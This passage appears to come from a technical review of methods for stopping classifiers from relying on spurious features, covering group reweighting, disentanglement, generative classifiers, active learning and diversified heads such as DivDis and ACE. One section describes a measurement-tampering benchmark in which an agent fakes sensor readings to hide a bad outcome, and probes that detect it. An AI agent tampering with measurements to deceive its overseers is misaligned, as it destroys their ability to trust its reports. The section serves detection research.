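These methods become usable again if the designer obtains even a few conflict examples from elsewhere, because the correlation is then no longer complete. Last-layer retraining can probably make the best use of so few examples because it fits the fewest weights, as long as the network still represents the intended feature. Hermann and Lampinen's probes suggest that a network may represent that feature less well after training on completely correlated data.

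### How the methods compare when exceptions are very rare

The original results for Group DRO and last-layer retraining came from datasets with more conflict examples than many applications have. Delzer and Bender tested both methods with far fewer. They made two versions of each of four datasets, and each version had 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric versions, the two features agreed on 98% of the pictures, which left eight training pictures and two validation pictures in each rare group. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a naturally occurring correlation and at least 93 training pictures in every group.

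They compared the two methods with three that rely on explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the unintended feature and projects it out. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then gives the correct label. If the correct label hasn't changed, the network responded to the unintended feature, and the new picture is added to the training set with that label as a conflict example.

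Worst-group accuracy on the symmetric versions and the follicles, with true group labels for the methods that need them, was:

| Task (unintended feature) | Before correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (opacity of a watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
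| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Follicle stage (follicle size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Averaged over all nine versions, mean accuracy across the groups rose from 64.7% to 68.8% with last-layer retraining, 71.3% with Group DRO and 84.1% with CFKD. But the experiment put the first two methods at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender took the balanced set for last-layer retraining from pictures the network had already trained on. This set usually had only 32 pictures, and the network mostly classified them perfectly already, so there was almost no error to learn from. On the follicles, where the balanced set had 372 pictures and the network got 18.4% of them wrong, last-layer retraining had the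 highest worst-group accuracy. They also applied Group DRO to a network that had already memorised the exceptions, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

By contrast, CFKD had a teacher trained on balanced data. The teacher stood in for a human expert, but it also supplied the information that the training set lacked. That information is why CFKD can work even when the features are completely correlated, as Bender and colleagues found when they introduced the method in 2023. CFKD deserves credit for using the information well, but the comparison doesn't show that it extracts more from the same data.

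Delzer and Bender tried to generate group labels automatically by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each decision. This worked well for background brightness but produced no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. On the tissue samples, the clustering picked out pictures with a black bar across them instead of the colour cast, and on the hair task it often grouped pictures by background colour. With only two validation pictures in a rare group, one picture changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points, so choosing the best settings was partly luck.

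A second comparison is more informative about simple rebalancing. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) subsampled three larger collections, which originally had about 40,000 to 100,000 training images each, so that the intended and unintended features agreed on 95% of the training images. The tasks, with the unintended feature in parentheses, were to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 (line thickness), detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (the patient's sex), and detect drusen, small deposits under the retina (an artificial noise filter).

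Besides oversampling the rare groups, they tested disentanglement, which splits the network's internal representation into a part *z*₁ for the diagnosis and a part *z*₂ for the unintended feature. Training penalises statistical dependence *D* between the parts:

L = L_classification + λ *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

They measured *D* in several ways, including distance correlation and a second network's estimate of mutual information. They also tried adversarial training, which trains the encoder so that another classifier can't recover the unintended feature from the encoder's output.

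The most demanding test reversed the correlation, so that the features disagreed on 95% of the images. Scores are AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, with 50% as chance:

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Adversarial training | 96% | 64% | 93% |
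| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| Mutual information | 98% | 85% | 97% |

Rebalancing alone accounted for most of the gain. It worked much better than similar methods did in Delzer and Bender's experiments, probably because the networks here had many more conflict examples to learn from. Rebalanced training also converged after only two epochs on the X-rays, which left little time for memorisation. The mutual-information method was much slower, taking 501 minutes to converge on the digits, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

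Distance correlation needed rebalancing to work on the X-rays, which may be because its penalty conflicts with the classification task when the labels are correlated. If *z*₁ predicts the diagnosis and *z*₂ predicts the patient's sex, and these labels agree in 95% of the images, then the two parts have to be dependent. Rebalancing resolves the conflict by removing the correlation between the labels. This can't be the full explanation, since the mutual-information penalty worked without rebalancing. With complete correlation the conflict is unavoidable, because two parts that both predict the same label perfectly can't be independent.

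Rebalancing changed what the networks relied on more than what they represented. Müller and Berens could still recover the noise filter from the diagnosis part of the rebalanced network with 80% accuracy, compared with 55% after adding the distance-correlation penalty. The benefit also depended on how strongly the features were correlated. On the digits, no method gained much when the features agreed on 85% or fewer of the training images, but at 98% the best ones gained 25 to 30 points.

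Neither comparison tested JTT or IRM. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested JTT, with all settings chosen by ordinary held-out accuracy, as a developer who doesn't know the unintended feature would have to do. JTT raised worst-group accuracy only from 32.2% to 32.9% on Waterbirds, and lowered it from 50.5% to 42.1% on a CelebA task of recognising blond hair.

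### Generative classifiers

A network trained on reweighted examples can still stop learning once it predicts the label. Li and colleagues change the task by training a generative classifier. It learns P(*x* | *y*), the probability of the input given the label, whereas an ordinary classifier learns P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the input. The generative classifier then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the largest P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*).

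For text, they trained a language model on documents that each began with a special token for the label. To classify a new document, the model computes the document's probability once with each label token in front:

log P(*x* | *y*) = Σ log P(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁, *y*)

The image classifier uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. The classifier adds noise to a picture, runs the model to remove the noise under each possible label, and picks the label that gives the smallest error.

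To model a HappyFaces picture, the network has to model the mouth as well as the letters, so it keeps learning after it can read the word. Li and colleagues checked this mechanism on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. The ordinary classifier's gradient from majority examples quickly vanished, while the generative classifier's gradients were similar for majority and minority examples and didn't shrink. They also ruled out the possibility that any practice at modelling text improves a classifier. Adding a text-modelling task to an ordinary classifier left its worst-group accuracy at about 35%, while the generative version of the same architecture reached 61.4%.

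The table gives accuracy in the worst group or, for the tissue samples, at a hospital that wasn't in the training data:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | JTT | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair in CelebA | 50.5% | 42.1% | 69.4% |
| Toxic comments | 53.3% | 55.6% | 61.4% |
| Land use in satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | 78.3% | 65.8% | 90.8% |

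All these networks started from random weights, so the Waterbirds figures aren't comparable with Sagawa and colleagues'. The Waterbirds result is impressive because the method used no information about backgrounds. The advantage was much smaller on CelebA, where an ordinary network scored 68.9% when the two classes were sampled equally. On the toxic comments, the generative classifier's accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Classification also takes a lot of computation, since the model has to process each input once per label, and diffusion models have to repeat this for several samples of noise.

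Generative classifiers give more weight to features that vary little within a class. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative classifier that models each class as a Gaussian. In their synthetic data, the intended feature had a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label, and a standard deviation σ of 0.15. The unintended feature was +*B* or −*B*, and its sign matched the label 90% of the time. More than a thousand other features were noise. LDA put almost no weight on the unintended feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression, the corresponding ordinary classifier, needed thousands of examples to do the same. When σ was 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test data.

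A calculation for unlimited data explains the reversal. LDA's score is the sum of one contribution from each feature, equal to 2 × mean × value ÷ variance. At σ = 0.15, a typical value of the intended feature contributes 2/0.0225 ≈ 89. The unintended feature has a mean of 0.8*B* and a variance of 0.36*B*², so it contributes only 4.4, whatever the value of *B*, and has little effect on the score. At σ = 0.6, the intended feature contributes only 5.6, while the unintended feature still contributes 4.4, about twice the ln 9 ≈ 2.2 that its evidence justifies. LDA would then classify about 63% of conflict examples correctly, compared with 84% for a classifier that weighed both features properly.

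The same formula implies that LDA would rely entirely on the unintended feature if it matched the label every time, because the feature would then have no variance within a class. In HappyFaces, printed letters probably vary less from picture to picture than smiles do, so a generative classifier could easily still rely on the word, even though it would have to learn both features.

### Forcing a network to learn further features

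Another approach is to make the network learn more features after it has found one that is sufficient. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* trains networks in successive rounds with projected gradient descent, which restricts the directions in which the weights can move. Networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the harder images in the training data than those from early rounds. The thesis reports that this method overcame spurious correlations in simple settings, without assumptions about the task, the loss or the architecture.

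In the linear model, the first round of training ends at weights proportional to (2, 1). If the second round may only use weights at right angles to (2, 1), the model's output on both training examples is always zero, so it can't learn anything. Blocking the learned direction removes both features because they never vary separately in the training data. Blocking only the first input number would give (0, 1), but someone would have to know to block that number. A deep network can avoid this problem if it represents the two features along different directions. Qiu and colleagues found this kind of separation, with the features located in largely separate groups of neurons.

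Gains have been uneven in more practical tests. Ensembles produced by projected gradient descent did no better on shifted data than ensembles of ordinary networks with different random seeds. A second technique trains the members of an ensemble to differ in which examples they represent as similar. It beat ordinary ensembles by a substantial margin in image classification, but in language modelling neither it nor several alternatives did better than using different random seeds.

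The image test fitted a new linear layer on top of the ensemble's representations, so labels were still needed to determine which features to use. It therefore makes sense to combine last-layer retraining with methods that force a network to learn both features, because retraining would then need only a few examples where the features conflict to switch the network from one to the other.

### Why no fixed preference suits every designer

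Suppose two designers supply the HappyFaces training set, but one wants a classifier for expressions and the other wants one for text. Any learning method gives both designers the same classifier or, if it involves chance, draws their classifiers from the same distribution. The designers want opposite answers on every conflict example, so accuracy on these examples, averaged over the two, is 50% for every method, including regularisation, generative training and random guessing. Li and colleagues reach a similar "no free lunch" conclusion from their Gaussian data, where neither the generative nor the ordinary classifier was better in all conditions.

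A fixed preference for certain features can still be useful, because designers want some features more often than others. Far more people want a tumour detector than a detector of hospital colour casts, so a method that favours tissue structure over colour would help most designers. But it would fail a laboratory that wanted to trace which hospital had prepared a slide, and the training labels alone couldn't reveal the mistake. In HappyFaces, one correct label for a smiling face marked SAD shows whether the designer wants to classify the expression or the text. This is why some methods train an ensemble to disagree and then have a person label the pictures its members classify differently.

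## Learning several candidate features and asking which was meant

The developer first uses unlabelled data that include conflict examples to train several classifiers that all fit the training labels but disagree with each other. A person then labels one or more of the inputs on which the classifiers disagree, and the developer keeps the classifier that matches the person's labels.

For HappyFaces, the query could be a smiling face marked SAD. Aligned AI points out that asking about it uses the person's time more efficiently than having them label an unfamiliar image for its own sake, because the answer also determines how to classify the other pictures in which the expression and the word conflict.

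Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, tried this by recreating an apocryphal story in which the Pentagon trained a neural network to find tanks and it learned to recognise the weather instead. They fine-tuned an image classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it separated the two by brightness. They then gave their method unlabelled pictures in which brightness and the presence of tanks were less strongly correlated, and it produced a second classifier. The two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show which one detected tanks. They reported no accuracy figures, and when a reader asked for technical details, the reply referred to a forthcoming paper.

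### What a query costs

If the mix rate is *r*, a developer who labels pictures at random needs 1/*r* labels on average to reach one conflict example. At a mix rate of 10%, that is ten labels, with a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the first ten contain no conflict example. If the developer can pick out a conflict example, one label is enough.

| Mix rate | Random labels, on average | Random labels for a 95% chance of a conflict example | Chosen queries |
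|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 1 |

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining candidates, so the developer needs at least log₂(*k*) answers to choose among *k* candidates, and as many as *k* − 1 if each answer rules out only one. In the earlier example with a coloured border as a third feature, 64 rules fit the labels. Choosing among them takes six answers, one for each empty cell of the grid.

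Even in HappyFaces, four rules fit the labels. If the person labels a smiling face marked SAD as "happy", that answer fits both "follow the expression" and "happy if either feature is happy". Asking once is enough only if the first step has already narrowed the candidates to two.

Mistakes by the labeller also increase the number of queries needed. If the labeller answers incorrectly 10% of the time, relying on one answer leads to the wrong classifier 10% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent answers reduces this to 2.8%.

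### Choosing queries by a model's uncertainty

Active learning, an older technique, can look for conflict examples with only one model. The developer trains the model on a small labelled set, has a person label the inputs about which the model is least certain, retrains it and repeats. In the most common version, uncertainty sampling, each unlabelled input gets the score

*a*(*x*) = −max over *y* of *p*(*y* | *x*)

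and the person labels the inputs with the highest scores. With two labels, these are the inputs whose probabilities are closest to 50%.

Uncertainty sampling can find conflict examples only if the model already gives the intended feature some weight, as the two-weight model shows. With weights (0.4, 0.2), the output is 1 on the training input (2, 1) but only 0.6 on the conflict input (2, −1), so the model is less certain about the conflict input and the person is asked to label it. With weights (0.5, 0), the output is 1 on both inputs, so uncertainty sampling can't distinguish them.

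Tamkin and colleagues compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling in 2022. Besides Waterbirds, they used three datasets:

- Treeperson, photographs in which people usually appear with buildings and scenes without people usually contain trees
- iWildCam, pictures from wildlife cameras, tested at new locations
- Amazon reviews, tested on new reviewers

The experiments on Waterbirds and Treeperson started with 40 labelled pictures and added 320 more, five at a time. The image model was BiT, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the text model was RoBERTa.

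| Dataset | Gain in accuracy with the same number of labels | Reduction in labels for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| iWildCam | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| Treeperson | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| Amazon reviews | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

Most of the improvement on Waterbirds came from the conflict pictures, on which accuracy rose by an average of 25 points. A random sample of 320 pictures would contain about 16 of these. Uncertainty sampling selected them far more often, although nobody had specified that backgrounds mattered. The advantage of uncertainty sampling also grew as the correlation between bird and background became stronger.

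Pretraining was essential for uncertainty sampling to help. When Tamkin and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights, uncertainty sampling gave no benefit or did harm. On Waterbirds, the network without pretraining selected images with water backgrounds whether they showed waterbirds or landbirds. The amount of pretraining data also mattered. With a BiT model pretrained on a smaller version of ImageNet, uncertainty sampling did no better than random sampling on iWildCam.

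Their proposed explanation is that pretraining makes both features easy to read from the network's activations with a linear classifier. Before fine-tuning, such a classifier identified the combination of bird and background 40% of the time for the pretrained network and 31% for the untrained one, where chance is 25%. This difference is fairly small to explain such a large effect. Uncertainty sampling also failed to help on tumour images and satellite photographs, perhaps because they differ so much from the pretraining data.

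### Later tests of active learning

Two groups studied the question again in 2026, and both found that uncertainty sampling beats random sampling but leaves much room for improvement. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with a much larger labelled set of 4,500 examples and added 500 in batches of 100. One of their datasets, Dominoes, joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. When they chose the batches by low confidence, 35.8% of the queried examples were conflict examples, compared with 3.6% under random sampling. But final accuracy on conflict examples was only 40.6%, compared with 25.4% under random sampling.

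The queries found the right examples, but the network learned poorly from them. Chew and Wang attribute this to dilution, because a batch of 100 is only about 2% of a training set of 4,600, and to memorisation, because a large network can memorise the batch.

Their remedy, called CAML, keeps the queried batch separate from the older labelled data. In the first round it minimises

L(θ) = L_old(θ) + L_query(θ − η∇L_old(θ))

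The second term is the error on the queried batch after a trial step that improves the fit to the old data. It favours weights from which learning the old data also helps with the conflict examples. In later rounds, the trial step uses the whole objective from the round before. On Dominoes, this raised accuracy on conflict examples by up to 27.8 points over simply adding the queries to the training set. Each round adds computation, because after *n* rounds each training step needs *n* + 1 passes through the network.

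Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, argue that uncertainty-based methods fail under spurious correlations, because a model that relies on the unintended feature can be confident and wrong. This is what happens in the two-weight model at (0.5, 0). Their measurements support a weaker claim. On ColoredMNIST, a set of digits whose colour usually predicts the label, they counted the labels needed to reach a given worst-group accuracy:

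| How they chose the examples | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Most uncertain examples | 350 | 736 | Not reached |
| Equal numbers from each source | 257 | 360 | Not reached |
| Most uncertain source first | 67 | 106 | 427 |

A source is a category in the metadata, such as the camera or hospital that produced an image. The method in the last row averages the model's uncertainty over all unlabelled examples from each source, then takes the whole batch from the source with the highest average. Averaging helps because individual uncertainty scores are unreliable.

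However, one of the four sources in this experiment contained all the conflict examples and nothing else, so much of the method's advantage came from the metadata. The advantage shrank when each source held a mixture. On real tumour images from five hospitals, the method still needed only 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy at the worst hospital, while sampling the most uncertain examples needed 370 and random sampling never reached it. Tamkin and colleagues had found no benefit on images from the same collection, but they used a different pretrained network and measure of success.

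### Three ways to make classifiers disagree

Three methods train an alternative classifier directly, rather than relying on one model's uncertainty to reveal the alternative. Each method trains two or more heads, usually separate output layers on a shared network. Every head has to fit the labelled data, and a penalty encourages the heads to make different predictions on the unlabelled data.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis, which makes the heads' answers statistically independent. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of unlabelled inputs on which the first head answers *a* and the second answers *b*. DivDis penalises the mutual information

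I = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

Lee and colleagues trained the heads to make independent predictions rather than to disagree as much as possible, because a classifier and its opposite disagree on every input while using the same feature. An optional term keeps the overall distribution of each head's predictions close to a chosen one, which prevents a head from predicting "happy" for every unlabelled picture. Each training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one.

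D-BAT, which Pagliardini and colleagues developed at the same time, does maximise disagreement. It trains the classifiers one after another and penalises the average of

−log [ *p*₁(0) *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) *p*₂(0) ]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to each label. The bracket is the probability that they disagree.

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, asks for disagreement on only some of the unlabelled inputs. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate. For each of the two ways to disagree, ACE selects the *k* inputs that the current heads consider most likely to show that disagreement, where *k* is usually half the bound times the number of unlabelled inputs, rounded down. Let T₀₁ and T₁₀ be the two selected sets. The penalty is

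(1/*k*) Σ over T₀₁ [ ℓ₁(0) + ℓ₂(1) ] + (1/*k*) Σ over T₁₀ [ ℓ₁(1) + ℓ₂(0) ]

where ℓ₁(0) is the first head's loss if the label were 0, and so on. The remaining inputs add nothing.

To see what each method assumes, suppose that the heads have become a perfect expression classifier and a perfect text classifier, that the labels are balanced, and that the mix rate is 10%:

| Method | Penalty on the correct pair | Mix rate at which the correct pair has the lowest possible penalty |
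|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.53 bits | 50% |
| D-BAT | Infinite | 100% |
| ACE | Zero if the bound is 10% or less | Any rate at or above the bound |

At a mix rate of 10%, training with DivDis can reduce the penalty by making the heads disagree on more pictures, including smiling faces marked HAPPY. D-BAT creates an even stronger incentive for this disagreement, while ACE creates none unless the bound is too high. A penalty of zero doesn't guarantee that the heads are the correct pair. Ordinary training, which has no penalty, also gives the correct pair the lowest possible loss, but it gives the same loss to two heads that both classify by the word.

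### One ACE update on two heads

An invented example shows how ACE makes two similar heads diverge. Suppose both heads have fitted the labelled HappyFaces pictures and favour the word. The developer feeds in one unlabelled picture from each cell and sets the bound at 50%, so *k* is 1 for each way the heads can disagree.

| Picture | Head 1: chance of "happy" | Head 2: chance of "happy" | Head 1 "happy", head 2 "sad" | Head 1 "sad", head 2 "happy" |
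|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Unsmiling, SAD | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Smiling, SAD | 0.45 | 0.30 | **0.32** | 0.17 |
| Unsmiling, HAPPY | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | **0.30** |

The last two columns show the products of the heads' probabilities. For the smiling face marked SAD, the chance that head 1 answers "happy" and head 2 answers "sad" is 0.45 × 0.70 ≈ 0.32. This is the highest value in its column, so ACE trains head 1 towards "happy" and head 2 towards "sad" on this picture. The unsmiling face marked HAPPY has the highest value in the other column, so ACE trains head 1 towards "sad" and head 2 towards "happy" on that picture.

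For simplicity, let each output move independently, with a step size of 1 on the log-odds. The gradient is the current probability minus its target. Head 1's probability of "happy" rises from 0.45 to 0.59 on the smiling face and falls from 0.60 to 0.45 on the unsmiling one. Head 2's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.24 on the smiling face and rises from 0.75 to 0.79 on the unsmiling one. Head 1's predictions now match the expression, and head 2's match the word more strongly than before, although neither picture had a label. In a real network the heads share most of their weights, so the update also affects predictions on other pictures.

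ACE repeats the selection for every batch. With a bound of 10% and the 64 unlabelled images per batch that Daniels and colleagues used, it would choose three images for each way the heads can disagree. If a batch contained no conflict images, ACE would still choose ordinary images and push the heads to disagree about them. Daniels and colleagues reduce this risk by gradually raising the bound from zero during training.

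### Results with completely correlated data

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, which has no conflict examples among its labelled pictures. DivDis with two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, whereas an ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8%. Using queries to choose the better network in such an ensemble gave only 36.0%. A person's answers cannot select a bird classifier if both networks have learned the background.

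DivDis also needed few labels. With four labelled pictures from the new distribution, it did better than last-layer retraining and another method, both of which added 128 such pictures to ordinary training. On the pairs of digits and vehicles described earlier, one well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head.

These tests suited DivDis well because the unlabelled pictures came from the balanced Waterbirds validation set, so the mix rate was 50%. DivDis did less well on the original CelebA task, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. JTT scored 81.1% on that task when the experimenters tuned it with group labels, but 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

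HappyFaces tests lower mix rates. Aligned AI scores a method by the accuracy of its two classifiers, averaged over the four cells. Two classifiers that both read the word perfectly would score 0.75, since one would be right on every picture and the other on half. Only scores above 0.75 are therefore informative. In its original benchmark post, Aligned AI compared DivDis with its own then-unpublished method. The best score at a mix rate of 10% was 0.925, and the best average over mix rates from 0% to 30% was 0.903.

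Aligned AI has a commercial interest in these methods. It partly funded the ACE paper, two of the six authors worked there, and the paper describes the method as "patent pending". The same team ran the comparisons between ACE and competing methods. The results below are plausible because they match what we would expect from the loss functions, but they would be more convincing if an independent group had produced them.

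Daniels and colleagues used six image, text and toy datasets with complete correlations, and varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data between 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They measured how much better each method predicted both features than ordinary training did. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true mix rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50%, ACE beat the other methods at mix rates of 50% or more and did poorly below that. DivDis was at its best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. D-BAT had low median accuracy throughout, probably because it needs one feature to be clearly simpler than the other, which wasn't true of every dataset.

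A developer could use these methods on partially correlated data as well. On the original Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues trained both heads on the bird labels and reported these accuracies:

| Method | Bird type, average | Background, average | Bird type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
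| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE with the higher bound recovered the background much better than DivDis did, which matters if the developer might have wanted a background classifier. Its lead on the worst group is unreliable, because DivDis's results varied by about eight points between runs. The lower bound was correct but too cautious for this dataset, and gave only a small gain over ordinary training.

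In a second version, they trained one head on labels for the bird and the other on labels for the background. D-BAT's average accuracy on bird type then rose to 89.6%. It seems to work much better when its first classifier learns one feature cleanly. A developer who didn't know about the background couldn't provide these extra labels, but the result helps to locate D-BAT's problem.

### Detecting tampered measurements

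In the vault thought experiment from earlier, a camera can show a diamond that is no longer there. Measurement tampering detection, a benchmark that Roger and colleagues published in 2023, turns this into a classification task. Several measurements indicate whether an outcome is good. On trusted examples they are always right, so "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements are positive" are either both true or both false. On untrusted examples, an agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. The classifier has to distinguish real positives from fake ones.

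This task doesn't need a query. Tampering happens only when the true outcome is bad, so whenever the two features disagree, the measurements are positive and the true outcome is bad. Daniels and colleagues therefore used only one of ACE's two kinds of disagreement. The developer wants the head that answers "bad" when the features disagree.

They tested ACE on two of the benchmark's datasets, one about a diamond in a vault and one of generated stories. In both, about 10% of the untrusted positives were fake. ACE did better than DivDis, and both beat the simpler baselines. A probe for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 0.961. ACE came within about 0.01 of it on the vault data but was further behind on the stories.

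The probe has more information than ACE because it learns from untrusted examples in which the measurements contradict each other, which suggests that an attempt to tamper partly failed. ACE ignores the measurements on untrusted examples. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful against an agent that never leaves such contradictions, but they didn't test that case. Their results for the probe were higher than those in the original benchmark paper (0.95 and 0.86), and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

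### Choosing the bound and the head

A developer who uses ACE has to guess the mix rate or a lower bound on it. Daniels and colleagues propose training with a range of bounds and watching the loss on held-out data, which should rise once the bound exceeds the true mix rate. The developer then picks the highest bound before the loss gets much worse. The change in loss was a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on more realistic images. But the method takes many training runs. The experimenters also knew the true mix rate and the test results when they chose the cutoff for how much worse the loss could get, so nobody knows how well the same cutoff would work on a new dataset.

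The experiments on mix rates also skip the second step. Daniels and colleagues scored the heads by using test labels to match each one to a feature. Their results therefore show whether the method produced a good classifier for each feature, but not how many answers someone would need to identify the intended one.

If the heads are imperfect, a single answer may favor the wrong head. Suppose the better head is right on 80% of the pictures on which the two disagree. A single query then selects the better head 80% of the time, and a majority over five randomly chosen disagreements does so 94% of the time. Lee and colleagues used 16 queries by default and chose the pictures on which the heads' outputs differed most. This saves labels, but the person has to be available after the first step, whereas someone can label a random sample in advance.

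### When the heads disagree about the wrong thing

Two heads can also disagree without either one having learned an intended candidate feature. Suppose half the HappyFaces pictures are bright and half are dark, for every combination of expression and word. One head could follow the expression in bright pictures and the word in dark ones, while the other does the reverse. Both heads would fit all the labels, and they would disagree on exactly the same pictures as a pure expression classifier and a pure text classifier.

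If the two kinds of conflict picture are equally common, DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all give this pair the same penalty as the correct pair. A person who labels a bright smiling face marked SAD as "happy" would select the first head. If the developer wanted an expression classifier, that head gets every dark conflict picture wrong. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that heads can fit the labelled data yet disagree because of unrelated features.

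The way networks learn usually prevents this. Daniels and colleagues argue that ACE pushes each classifier's boundary into regions with few examples, and they assume that such gaps tend to separate human concepts. If smiling and unsmiling faces form distinct clusters in the network's representation, a boundary between them is easier to learn than one that changes direction with the lighting.

A commenter on Aligned AI's post raised a related objection, that HappyFaces is really a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and use the labelled pictures to identify two of them, the smiling faces marked HAPPY and the unsmiling faces marked SAD. It could then assign the other two clusters to "happy" and "sad" in both possible ways, producing the two classifiers. The commenter didn't expect this simple version to win, because the clustering step ignores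 the labels, but thought a specialised clustering method could do well.

The objection is largely right about HappyFaces, whose designers tell everyone that two features and four combinations matter. The methods still have some use, because finding the right clusters in photographs is difficult and the labels help. But a high score is weak evidence of how a method would cope with data that also cluster by lighting, age or camera. The commenter suggested that a developer may need more than two classifiers for such data, and each additional candidate raises the number of queries.

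### Questions that a person can answer

Querying requires an example to ask about and someone who knows the answer. Tamkin and colleagues note that a model can't request a label for an example that isn't in the unlabelled pool. At a mix rate of zero, the unlabelled data contain no conflict examples for any of the methods in this section to find. Aligned AI ultimately aims for a method that needs only a single conflict image, or even a hypothetical one that the system predicts it might meet.

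The person must also be able to judge the example. They can't do this when the unintended feature is their own judgement, as when code has bugs that an engineer can't see. HappyFaces avoids this difficulty because anyone can tell a smile from a word.

Sometimes the developer can choose between the heads without a conflict example. Lee and colleagues made heatmaps showing which parts of each digit-and-vehicle image influenced each head. On an ordinary training picture, both heads gave the same answer, but one responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Someone who knew the task was to classify vehicles could pick the right head from that one picture, if the heatmaps were accurate and the two features occupied different parts of the image.

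## Feedback that explains which feature matters

A label gives the correct answer for one input. An explanation adds which property of the input makes that answer correct, so it also applies to inputs that nobody has labelled. Suppose a designer supplies the HappyFaces training pictures together with the sentence "judge the face, not the writing". We can write the sentence as a condition on the classifier *f*, that changing the word never changes the answer:

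*f*(face, HAPPY) = *f*(face, SAD) for every face

Four rules fit the HappyFaces labels, but only one of them meets this condition:

| Rule | Does changing the word change the answer for a smiling face? | For an unsmiling face? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the expression | No | No |
| Follow the word | Yes | Yes |
| "Happy" if either feature is happy | No | Yes |
| "Happy" only if both are | Yes | No |

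The condition extends the existing labels to the empty cells of the grid, which are the combinations of features missing from the training data. The training pictures show that a smiling face marked HAPPY is "happy", so if the writing doesn't matter, a smiling face marked SAD must be "happy" too. With a coloured border as a third feature, six combinations are missing, and the instruction "ignore the writing and the border" is enough to label all of them, which would otherwise take six answered queries.

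A sentence explaining which feature matters helps only if something converts it into a condition on the classifier. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, call this step interpreting the explanation. A developer can write the condition by hand as a formula, or rely on a language model that can already interpret the sentence. Most of the successes and failures described below depend on how well this step works.

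### Penalties on parts of the input

In an early version of this idea, the developer writes the interpretation into the loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained models by constraining their explanations, meaning measures of how much each part of an input affects the output. In a typical penalty of this kind, a person marks the parts of each training input that the model should not use. Let *A*ᵢ*d* be 1 if part *d* of input *i* is marked and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

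L = Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + λ Σ *A*ᵢ*d* (∂*f*(*x*ᵢ)/∂*x*ᵢ*d*)²

The second term is large when a small change to a marked part would change the output a lot.

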